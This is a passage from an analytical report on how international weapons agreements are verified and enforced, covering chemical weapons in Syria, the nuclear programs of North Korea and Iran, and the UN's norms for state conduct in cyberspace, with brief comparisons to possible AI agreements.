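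The political objection is stronger than the legal one. The 82 states in favor were fewer than half of the members, and the decision hurt an organization that had nearly always worked by consensus. Members fought over the team's funding that November before passing the budget by 99 votes to 27. A majority with the power to name perpetrators might also abuse it, which is a reason to require published evidence and a stated standard of proof.

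### The dispute over Douma

Douma became the main test of that power. On April 7, 2018, residents and medical workers in the town, near Damascus, reported a chemical attack during a government offensive to retake it. The rebels holding the town negotiated their surrender the next morning. Syria and Russia said that armed groups had staged the incident with Western help. Russia vetoed a proposal for a new investigative mechanism on April 10, and on April 14 the United States, the United Kingdom and France bombed Syrian government sites. The Fact-Finding Mission first reached the scene on April 21, two weeks after the attack. By then Syrian forces and Russian military police controlled the town.

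In the same month, Dutch authorities caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, trying to hack the OPCW's computer network from a car parked beside its headquarters. The Netherlands expelled them on April 13 and made the case public in October. Russia called their trip routine. The operation may have had little to do with Syria, because the OPCW was also dealing with the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. Either way, Russia was a party to the convention, and its officers were trying to hack the organization that carries out the convention's inspections.

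In March 2019, the Fact-Finding Mission reported that it had reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. Two yellow industrial cylinders, one on a roof and the other in a bedroom, were a possible source. The mission's mandate didn't allow it to say who had put them there.

Two months later, a group of British academics who disputed Western accounts of the war published an internal assessment by an OPCW engineer, Ian Henderson. He had compared the damage to the cylinders and buildings with what a fall from an aircraft should produce, and thought it more probable that someone had placed the cylinders by hand. That November WikiLeaks released an email in which a second inspector complained that an edited draft of the mission's first report misrepresented the evidence, overstating the case for chlorine and leaving out doubts about whether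 the victims' symptoms matched chlorine exposure.

These were specific technical claims from people who knew the case, and they deserved a technical answer. Russia used them in its campaign against the OPCW. In January 2020 it arranged an informal meeting of Security Council members where Henderson spoke by video. Russian diplomats cited the leaks as evidence that the whole organization was unreliable.

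The OPCW responded in February 2020 with an inquiry by outside investigators into the breach of confidentiality. The inquiry concluded that Henderson had played a minor supporting role and lacked access to all the evidence, and that the second inspector had left in August 2018, before most of the analysis. OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias stood by the mission's conclusions and denied that the two men were whistleblowers. But an inquiry into a leak couldn't establish whether a cylinder had fallen from the sky, and anyone who suspected a cover-up still had no detailed reply to Henderson's calculations.

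That reply came in January 2023, almost five years after the attack, in the attribution team's report on Douma. In *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council*, Santiago Oñate (2023), who headed the team, explained how it had tested several scenarios, including the Syrian and Russian claim that the attack was staged. The team examined more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data from 70 samples. It also brought in a chemist and a toxicologist who had not worked on the case before.

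The chemist looked for compounds that don't occur in nature and form only when reactive chlorine is present. Their type and location at both sites indicated concentrated gas from the cylinders and ruled out household bleach. Wood from the two buildings had the same chemical signature. To fake this, someone would have had to reproduce how gas spreads through two buildings without knowing where inspectors would later take samples.

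The toxicologist reviewed anonymized accounts from 55 people. Two independent models of how the gas spread supported witnesses' accounts of how quickly they fell ill. Images of the dead showed no wounds suggesting another cause of death. Rigor mortis indicated that the victims had died no more than about 9 to 16 hours before rescuers carried the bodies out, which fits an attack the previous evening. The timing alone doesn't rule out deaths elsewhere on the same day, but the team found no evidence that anyone had moved bodies into the building.

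On Henderson's question, specialists in munitions, ballistics and trajectories concluded that the damage was inconsistent with someone placing the cylinders by hand and that a helicopter had dropped both. Flight observers had recorded at least five helicopters of the relevant type over the city at the time. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had carried out the attack. One cylinder ruptured on a roof and killed 43 people whom the team could name, 19 of them children. The other leaked slowly into an empty apartment.

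"Reasonable grounds" is the usual standard for international inquiries and is lower than proof in a criminal court. The full report, OPCW (2023), acknowledges that Syria never let the attribution team visit the sites. Oñate told the Council that Syria had not replied to requests for information, and that Russia, when asked for concrete evidence, had sent only its legal objection to the team's existence. The team drew no inference from Syria's silence. Russia rejected the report even though the team's case is strong. The chemistry, ballistics, witness accounts and flight records all support the same conclusion, and an error in one would not invalidate the others.

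### The suspension of Syria's vote

By then the OPCW had punished Syria over earlier attacks. In its first report, in April 2020, the attribution team concluded that Syria's air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities involved and all its remaining weapons, and to resolve the outstanding questions about its declaration. Syria did none of these things.

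On April 21, 2021, the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights. Newsday noted that this was the first time the OPCW had imposed this penalty on a member. Syria lost its votes in the Conference and the Council, and could not stand for a Council seat or hold office. It remained a party with all its obligations, whereas expulsion would have freed it from inspections. Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, regards Syria's continued obligations as an important feature of the decision.

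Russia and Syria said the vote had turned a technical agency into a political instrument of Western governments. Deciding on a penalty is political, and the abstentions suggest that many governments were uneasy. But leaving the matter to the Security Council would have been no less political, because Russia would have decided it alone with its veto. The convention expressly allows the Conference to suspend a member that fails to correct a violation, so the legal case was firmer than in 2018.

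The suspension was also a weak penalty. A government that had survived years of civil war could do without its vote at the OPCW, and Syria's obstruction continued. In the deterrence model's terms, inspectors had raised the chance of detection while Russia kept the penalty low. The heavier penalties, the American strikes after Khan Shaykhun and the joint strikes after Douma, came from outside the convention. The OPCW has so far attributed no attack after Douma to the Syrian government. The 2018 strikes may have deterred further use, but by then Assad had also retaken much of the territory he wanted.

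### What inspectors found after Assad's fall

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened the country to the inspectors. Arias visited Damascus two months later and called the visit a reset after "eleven years of obstruction," according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025). Outsiders rarely get to compare a cheating state's declaration with what it had kept.

Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reported more than 100 additional suspected locations. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 of these and thought that Syria should perhaps have declared at least four. Samples from barrels buried at one site contained two chemical warfare agents.

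The largest discovery came that month, when inspectors working with Syrian officials searched undeclared sites along the northern coast and in central Syria. According to Abdulghany, they recovered more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, ingredients for sarin, and production equipment. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. In June, Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites and a chemical used to make nerve agents.

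In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions it had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014. Inspectors identified more suspected weapons equipment in early November, according to the Syrian state news agency report *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). Later that month the OPCW announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, according to *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026).

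The finds confirm what the Secretariat had been saying since 2014, but they don't yet show how much Assad hid. The 42 bombs were empty, and nothing announced so far is close to the 1,300 tonnes that left the country in 2014. On present evidence, the original operation removed most of the arsenal but left Syria with enough to keep killing people. That assessment could change, because 19 of the 26 issues with the declaration remain open, and the OPCW says they involve potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions.

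A complete count of Syria's chemical weapons may be impossible. Israel bombed known stockpiles after Assad fell, saying it wanted to keep them from extremists, and Syria says repeated Israeli attacks have since interrupted the searches. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria reported the location to the OPCW. The inspectors left the country in March 2026, after the American and Israeli war against Iran began, and returned only when security improved. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts a fully accurate declaration will ever be possible.

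The Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus on July 9, 2026. Syria had still not met the conditions set in 2020, so members had first passed a decision allowing the Council to restore the rights for progress. This was reasonable, because the government was cooperating and had inherited the problem. Insisting on the original terms would have penalized it for records and weapons that its predecessor may have destroyed.

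Russia joined that consensus but kept disputing the discoveries. Its representative told the Security Council in September that no clear, verifiable evidence tied them to Assad's government and that armed groups had held much of Syria during the war, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). The representative also pointed out that Islamic State had used chemical weapons, and the OPCW's attribution team had blamed the group for an attack in 2015. But the rebels had no air force, so they are an unlikely source of aerial bombs. Russia no longer had an ally in Damascus to protect, yet it still argued that the OPCW had no legitimate power to assign blame. Its objection may have been partly about that power all along, though dropping the objection would also have meant admitting that its defense of Assad was wrong.

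## North Korea, Iran and the nuclear agreements

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other parties give up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate disarmament. They must also accept safeguards, the accounting and inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration with measurements, seals and cameras. If inspectors suspect that material is missing, they can ask to visit other sites, but they can't force their way in. Article X of the treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. Since the party itself makes that judgment, a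 state can acquire nuclear technology as a member and then leave.

North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after inspectors caught it hiding plutonium. Iran is still a party, and in 2015 it accepted much tighter limits under a separate deal. It broke those limits only after the United States abandoned the deal.

### How inspectors caught North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 at the urging of the Soviet Union, which had offered it power reactors. It should have concluded a safeguards agreement within 18 months but took until 1992, arguing that it couldn't accept inspections while the United States kept nuclear weapons in South Korea. The United States withdrew those weapons in 1991. In May 1992 North Korea declared that in a single operation in 1990 it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb.

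Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant extracts it chemically. Inspectors wiped surfaces in North Korea's reprocessing plant at the Yongbyon nuclear site, and laboratories dated the plutonium traces. The isotope plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 starts at zero in each batch. After t years it is roughly 2^(t/14.3) − 1, or 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. A single operation would have left plutonium of a single age, but the samples had several ages and pointed to reprocessing in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also had a different composition from the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors, so the two hadn't come from the same operation.

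This proved the declaration false, but the missing amount could have been grams or kilograms. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores, and samples from them might have shown how much was missing. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect both. North Korea replied that they were military sites and that the agency was acting for American intelligence. On March 12 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

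### The Agreed Framework

The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which in May 1993 asked the country to reconsider its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China abstained and opposed sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. The next spring, however, it unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors take the measurements that would have shown how much plutonium the reactor had produced. The United States prepared plans to bomb the Yongbyon nuclear complex but feared a war in which North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul.

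Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang that June, and in October 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year, steps toward normal relations, and, by a target date of 2003, two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons. North Korea did not have to account for its missing plutonium until the new reactors were well advanced, so the deal put off the dispute that had started the crisis.

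Each side had grounds for complaint. The oil often arrived late because Congress was reluctant to pay for it, and builders poured the first concrete for the new reactors only in August 2002. Washington eased few sanctions before 2000, and President George W. Bush called North Korea part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002. The United States complained that North Korea had secretly begun work on enriching uranium, a second route to a bomb. US officials said that the North Koreans admitted this when confronted in October 2002. Pyongyang denied it, and American intelligence agencies later became less sure how far the work had gone. In 2010, however, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant.

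The secret enrichment was the more serious breach, since it gave North Korea a way around the freeze. But the American response ended the freeze itself, which had been working for eight years. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in late 2002, and North Korea then expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor. The two larger reactors, which could together have produced plutonium for dozens of weapons a year, were never finished.

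On January 10, 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the required notice in 1993. Other governments have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on October 9, 2006, and five more by 2017.

### Why detection did not stop North Korea

The deterrence model assumes that a cheat who is caught loses the benefit of cheating. North Korea lost little. It kept its plutonium, its plants and its scientists, and it could finish the weapon in the open. For such a state the condition for cheating becomes

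G − pL > C

because it gains G whether or not others detect it. With the earlier values (G = 10, C = 2, L = 20), the state cheats when the chance of detection is below 0.4, compared with 0.27 before. If the penalty is only 5, it cheats even when detection is certain. An AI agreement would have the same problem if inspectors could find a forbidden training run but nobody could make the state stop it.

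The penalty was low because war over Yongbyon would have put millions of South Koreans at risk, and because China, North Korea's main trading partner, didn't want its neighbor to collapse. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until after the 2006 test, more than 13 years after the IAEA first reported the breach.

North Korea secretly violated the NPT and then withdrew under its exit clause, but there is little sign that it wanted the treaty to fail. It had no interest in seeing South Korea or Japan acquire nuclear weapons. Both stayed in the treaty, as did every other party, partly because American security guarantees made it less dangerous to go without such weapons. The NPT therefore survived the violation better than the agreements with North Korea did.

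### Russia's veto of the sanctions monitors

The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test and made them much stricter over the next decade, with Russia and China voting in favor. From 2009 a panel of experts, which included a Russian and a Chinese member, investigated violations for the council, which had to renew the panel's mandate every year. On March 28, 2024, 13 members voted to renew it and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the renewal, and the panel closed at the end of April.

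Russia argued that the sanctions had not made the region safer, that they needed an expiry date or regular review, and that the panel had become a tool of Western governments. Its objection to sanctions without an end date was reasonable. But by then Russia was firing North Korean shells and missiles at Ukraine, in breach of an embargo it had voted for, and the panel was investigating the transfers. Russia gained from the failure of the sanctions and acted to weaken them, which fits the definition of a spoiler more closely than North Korea's own conduct. Russia couldn't repeal the sanctions because the United States would have vetoed that. The panel was easier to remove because its mandate had an end date and one veto was enough to block its renewal, as with the chemical weapons investigators in Syria.

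In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and five European countries set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). It has no UN mandate, so Russia can't veto it. The team's first report, in May 2025, covered North Korea's military cooperation with Russia. The second, that October, covered the country's cyber theft and its information technology workers who earn money abroad.

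The third report, MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), covered North Koreans working abroad, whom UN members should have sent home by 2019. It estimated that 35,600 to 101,280 of them were working in at least 17 countries and earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Most were in China. Another 15,000 to 30,000 were in Russia, where some were building military drones. The report accused the Russian government of using a visa scheme to disguise workers as students.

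The wide ranges show how little outsiders can see. The team relies on intelligence from its members and on open sources, and acknowledges that it can't independently verify every media report it uses. It warned 35 governments of its findings before publication and printed responses that contained new information, but it lacks the authority that the UN panel had from including Russian and Chinese experts. North Korea calls the team a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*).

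The findings have had some effect. In October 2026, 11 countries and the European Union cited them and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). But the new sanctions bind only the countries that impose them and those afraid of losing business there. In June, a human rights group in Seoul found that North Korea's banned coal exports had rebounded through a shipping network in China and Russia, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). The panel's closure may have contributed, but North Korea was already evading the coal ban while the panel existed, and the 2019 deadline for sending workers home also passed during that time.

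### The limits and inspections of the Iran deal

Iran's potential route to a bomb was enriching uranium. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce both, so a civilian enrichment plant is also a potential weapons plant. Iran had built such plants in secret and ignored Security Council orders to stop enriching. In July 2015 it agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union.

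Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. It put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage, removed the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium, and shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. The other parties lifted most nuclear-related sanctions in January 2016.

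The inspections went beyond ordinary safeguards. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and to undeclared sites. Inspectors also monitored its uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so a secret enrichment plant would have needed secret supplies of uranium and machines. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, five of the eight participants in the agreement's commission could vote to order it to grant access. Iran, Russia and China had only three votes together, so they could not block the order. The whole process could take no more than 24 days.

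The rules for restoring UN sanctions on Iran were also designed to get around a patron's veto. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help restore them. The North Korean panel's monitoring, by contrast, lapsed unless the council voted to continue it.

The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal, apart from slightly exceeding a limit on heavy water twice in 2016. The Trump administration itself told Congress twice in 2017 that Iran was complying.

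### How the United States ended the deal

On May 8, 2018, President Trump nevertheless pulled the United States out of the deal. He objected that its main limits would expire, that it didn't cover ballistic missiles or the armed groups Iran supported, and that sanctions relief was paying for both. He also cited stolen Iranian files on past nuclear weapons research, which Israel had just published, as proof that Iran had lied. The expiry dates were a real weakness, since Iran would eventually have been free to build a large enrichment industry. But the enrichment and stockpile caps would have lasted until 2031, which left more than 12 years to negotiate an extension. The files mostly concerned work before 2004, and they were a reason to keep the inspectors.

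The United States then restored sanctions on Iran and on foreign companies that traded with it. European governments wanted to keep the deal, but their companies chose access to the American market over trade with Iran, and a European payment system set up for that trade completed only one transaction. The United States said it wanted a stricter agreement, but by punishing others for honoring the existing one, it acted as a spoiler toward this deal even while it upheld the NPT. The deal had elaborate procedures for detecting and punishing Iranian violations but no comparable penalty for a sponsor that stopped honoring its own commitments. It was also a political agreement that the US Senate had never ratified, so a new president could leave it by announcement.

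Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year after the American exit, then broke them in stages. In July 2019 it exceeded the 300-kilogram cap on enriched uranium and enriched to about 4.5 percent. It reached 20 percent in January 2021 and 60 percent that April, after an explosion at its Natanz enrichment plant that it blamed on Israel. It announced these steps and cited a clause that let it stop performing its commitments if others failed to perform theirs. The early steps looked like bargaining, because Iran could have reversed them in return for sanctions relief. The 60 percent enrichment is harder to explain that way, because Iran had no convincing civilian use for the uranium, which is a short technical step from weapons grade.

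Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency estimated that Iran had 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium as of June 13, 2025, almost 50 times the deal's cap. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent. That would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, by an IAEA measure quoted in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

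The American exit from the 2015 deal doesn't excuse everything Iran did. The IAEA had a separate, older inquiry into uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared, and the NPT required Iran to answer its questions regardless of the deal. On June 12, 2025, the agency's board found that Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019 breached its safeguards agreement.

### The strikes and the loss of access

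That same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22, and the fighting ended two days later. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

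France, Germany and the United Kingdom then started the 30-day procedure for restoring UN sanctions, hoping to bring Iran back to inspections and talks. The United States had tried to use the same procedure in 2020, but most of the Security Council rejected its claim because it had left the deal. In September 2025 the procedure worked as designed. Russia and China proposed a delay but won only four of the 15 votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Russia and China have refused to recognize the result, which weakens the sanctions.

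Earlier that September, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister had agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections. Iran carried out none of them, though it allowed some visits to undamaged sites. Tehran ended the agreement on November 20, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium. Grossi attended talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on February 17 and 26, 2026. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped entirely.

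Inspectors next entered an Iranian facility on June 1, when they began a three-day visit to the undamaged Bushehr power plant. They had to follow the rest of the program from commercial satellite photographs. In early 2026, these showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but they couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Bushehr was still the only site inspected in the quarter before the board's November meeting.

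Iran blames the attacks for the loss of access. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim, according to Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei made the same argument in Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran does have reason to fear that attackers could use an inventory of its uranium to choose targets. The IAEA acknowledges that the situation is unprecedented but maintains that Iran can't suspend its safeguards agreement.

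The danger at bombed sites doesn't explain all of Iran's refusals. Iran refused even when the IAEA offered to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran, without visiting the plant. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the United States and three European governments cited the IAEA's view that no technical or nuclear safety problem now prevents visits to the damaged sites. President Masoud Pezeshkian has said that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran therefore seems to be using access as leverage in negotiations.

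On September 9, 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. It was the first such referral in 20 years, but ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) noted that Russian and Chinese vetoes made new penalties unlikely.

### Whether force worked better than the deal

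Supporters of the strikes can point to results that inspectors never achieved. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, and that Iranian officials later said the damage had stopped the country's enrichment. The 2015 deal was also no longer an alternative by June 2025. Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent and was giving inspectors less access every year.

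But the strikes left the uranium unaccounted for. In February 2026, the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of the 60 percent material was intact. The agency doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. According to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*, the IAEA's assessment had barely changed after three months of the second war. The table compares the situation at three dates.

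| | Under the deal, 2016–2018 | Before the strikes, June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | 60% | Unverified |
| Enriched uranium | Below about 203 kg | About 9,875 kg | Unverified |
| Enrichment plants in operation | Two, both at Natanz | Three | None known |
| Inspectors' access | Declared sites, centrifuge workshops and the right to seek access elsewhere | Declared sites only | Bushehr only |

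The deal did better than the strikes on every row of the table except the number of plants, and it did so without a war. Its advantage lasted only as long as its sponsors kept to it, but the effect of the bombing isn't permanent either. Iran still knows how to build centrifuges, and the agency has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since 2021. The comparison matters for AI because some proposed agreements would rely on sabotage to stop forbidden projects.

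Earlier attacks on nuclear programs had mixed results. Israel bombed a reactor near Baghdad in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger secret weapons program, which inspectors found and dismantled after the 1991 Gulf War. Israel's 2007 attack on a reactor in Syria seems to have ended that project. Each attack destroyed a single building that the program couldn't easily replace. Iran's program, by contrast, was spread over many sites, and its highly enriched uranium could be moved by truck.

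The strikes may also have strengthened the case within Iran for building a bomb. Members of parliament submitted a bill in September 2026 to leave the NPT, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), and were still debating withdrawal in November. North Korea, which left the treaty and tested a weapon, has not been bombed. Iran has done neither so far, and threats to leave can also be a bargaining tactic, so it is too early to tell whether the strikes prevented an Iranian bomb or made one more likely.

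The United States and Iran have meanwhile returned to trading sanctions relief for nuclear limits, as they did in 2015. A June 2026 memorandum called for Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium in return for a sanctions waiver, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Fighting flared again in September, but the two sides were back in talks by November, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026). Iran's security chief still refuses to send the uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Even if Iran agrees to dilute it at home, inspectors would first have to find and measure a stockpile they last checked before the bombing began.

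## The United Nations norms for state conduct in cyberspace

In 2015 a UN expert group recommended eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and the General Assembly endorsed them without opposition. The norms are voluntary, and nobody verifies compliance. Inspectors can weigh uranium and test soil for nerve agents, but they have no comparable way to check what a government's hackers are doing. Russia, China and the United States all helped to write the norms, and all three have since been accused of hacking the kinds of systems the norms are supposed to protect. The accusations rarely do the accused government much harm, because it can deny the operation and its accusers are reluctant to reveal how they know.

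### How the expert group agreed on the norms

Russia brought information security to the UN in 1998 and has sought a treaty on it ever since. The United States and most other members resisted, arguing that existing international law already applied, that the same software serves civilian and military purposes, and that the technology would change faster than diplomats could write rules. The United States also had the most advanced cyber capabilities, and so the most to lose from limits on them. In *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?*, Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart (2026) sharply criticize Russia's campaign, and Painter was once the State Department's chief cyber diplomat. But they acknowledge that around 2010 the United States set out to derail the treaty by joining Russia in proposing voluntary norms instead.

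The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) sets out eleven norms. Experts from 20 countries met four times between July 2014 and June 2015 and adopted the report by consensus. Three of the norms call for restraint. States should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. They should not damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids. They should not harm the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents, or use their own teams for attacks. The other eight concern cooperation and good practice. States should work together on security, consider all relevant information about an incident, help one another prosecute criminals and terrorists, respect human rights online, protect their own infrastructure, answer requests for help from countries under attack, keep the supply chain for computer products secure, and encourage people to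 report software flaws.

American diplomats had wanted the norms on critical infrastructure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*. But the ban on damaging it applies only when a state's activity is "contrary to its obligations under international law," and governments disagree about what the law forbids in cyberspace. Only 37 states had published a position on the question by October 2026 (Khotcholava, 2026, *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*). A government that considers its own attack lawful can claim that the norm doesn't apply.

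The experts created no inspectorate, reporting duty or complaints procedure. Governments with strong cyber forces didn't want such a system, and it would have been hard to design. A cyber weapon is software that a state can copy and hide on any computer. Showing it to inspectors would usually destroy its value, because others could then repair the flaw it exploits. Attackers also often work through machines in several uninvolved countries. The experts warned that tracing an attack to a state's territory may not be enough to blame that state, and that accusations "should be substantiated." They didn't specify what evidence would be enough or who should judge it.

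### Attacks and denials

On December 23, 2015, the General Assembly adopted a resolution, introduced by Russia, that called on states to be guided by the experts' report. That same day, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. A second attack blacked out part of Kyiv a year later. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of Russia's GRU over both attacks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. The charges also covered NotPetya, destructive software that spread worldwide in 2017 and cost three victims alone nearly $1 billion.

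Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the charges "rampant Russophobia," according to SecurityWeek's *Russia Dismisses Hacking Allegations as ‘Russophobia’*. That December he responded similarly when American officials blamed Russia for breaking into government networks through software made by SolarWinds, The Moscow Times (2020) reported. The SolarWinds operation seems to have been espionage, which the norms don't clearly prohibit. The attacks on the grid are much closer to what the experts meant to prohibit.

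China has faced similar accusations. In February 2024 the United States and four allies announced that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had gained access to American energy, water, transport and communications systems so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. Chinese officials denied it, and a Chinese cybersecurity agency claimed that American agencies had invented the story. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva and linked them to American support for Taiwan. Even if that account is right, it isn't clear that China broke the norm on infrastructure, which covers damage and disruption but not gaining access in preparation for an attack.

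The United States appears to have prepared in the same way. In June 2019 the *New York Times* reported that American forces had placed software inside Russia's power grid as a warning to Moscow. President Trump called the story untrue. But in January 2026 he suggested that American "expertise" had turned off the lights in Caracas during the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. His administration described the raid as a law enforcement operation. Iranian officials blamed Israel, an American ally, when a cyberattack shut down most of Iran's gas stations in December 2023. A hacker group claimed responsibility and called the attack a response to Iranian aggression, while Israel declined to comment.

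Groups like that one make denial easier. At UN talks in July 2026, several delegations complained that state operations, criminal gangs and political hackers were becoming harder to tell apart, and that states were using proxies for plausible deniability. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, recorded the complaint in its summary, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Delegations also warned that AI was automating the search for software flaws and letting groups with fewer resources carry out attacks. If more groups can mount a serious attack, a suspected government has more plausible culprits to blame.

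### Rival UN groups and a permanent forum

The next expert group failed to agree on a report in June 2017. The American expert, Michele Markoff, blamed governments that would not confirm how the laws of war, self-defense and countermeasures apply to cyber operations, and suggested that they wanted to act without constraints. Cuba's expert answered that the proposed text would let powerful states treat a cyber incident as an armed attack and respond with sanctions or force. That objection had some merit, since the attacked state would also decide whom to blame, but refusing to discuss which laws apply also suits any government that plans to keep attacking.

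In 2018 the General Assembly approved two processes. Russia won a vote of 119 to 46 for a working group open to all UN members, and the United States won 138 to 12 for another small group of experts. Many governments voted for both. The rivalry did less damage than it might have, because both groups reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the eleven norms. The open group also partly answered a complaint from Cuba and Iran that a few governments had written the norms for everyone else.

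A second open group met from 2021 to 2025. Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, counted more than 800 statements about the norms over the group's 11 sessions, but the delegations agreed on no new norms. Russia, Iran, Cuba and others wanted binding rules. They argued that voluntary norms can't keep the peace, and Russia added that such norms favor the states with the most advanced capabilities. The United States, European governments and others replied that the problem was that states weren't complying with the existing norms.

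Russia's own conduct makes its argument harder to accept. It submitted a review of how its domestic laws complied with the norms, then joined Iran in opposing tools to help other countries apply them. Its draft treaty would also bar governments from using unproven accusations to justify sanctions, which would protect a state that hides its attacks well. Violations may even help Russia's case, since each one suggests that voluntary norms don't work. But the attacks on Ukraine had obvious military and political purposes, so they are poor evidence of a plan to discredit the norms.

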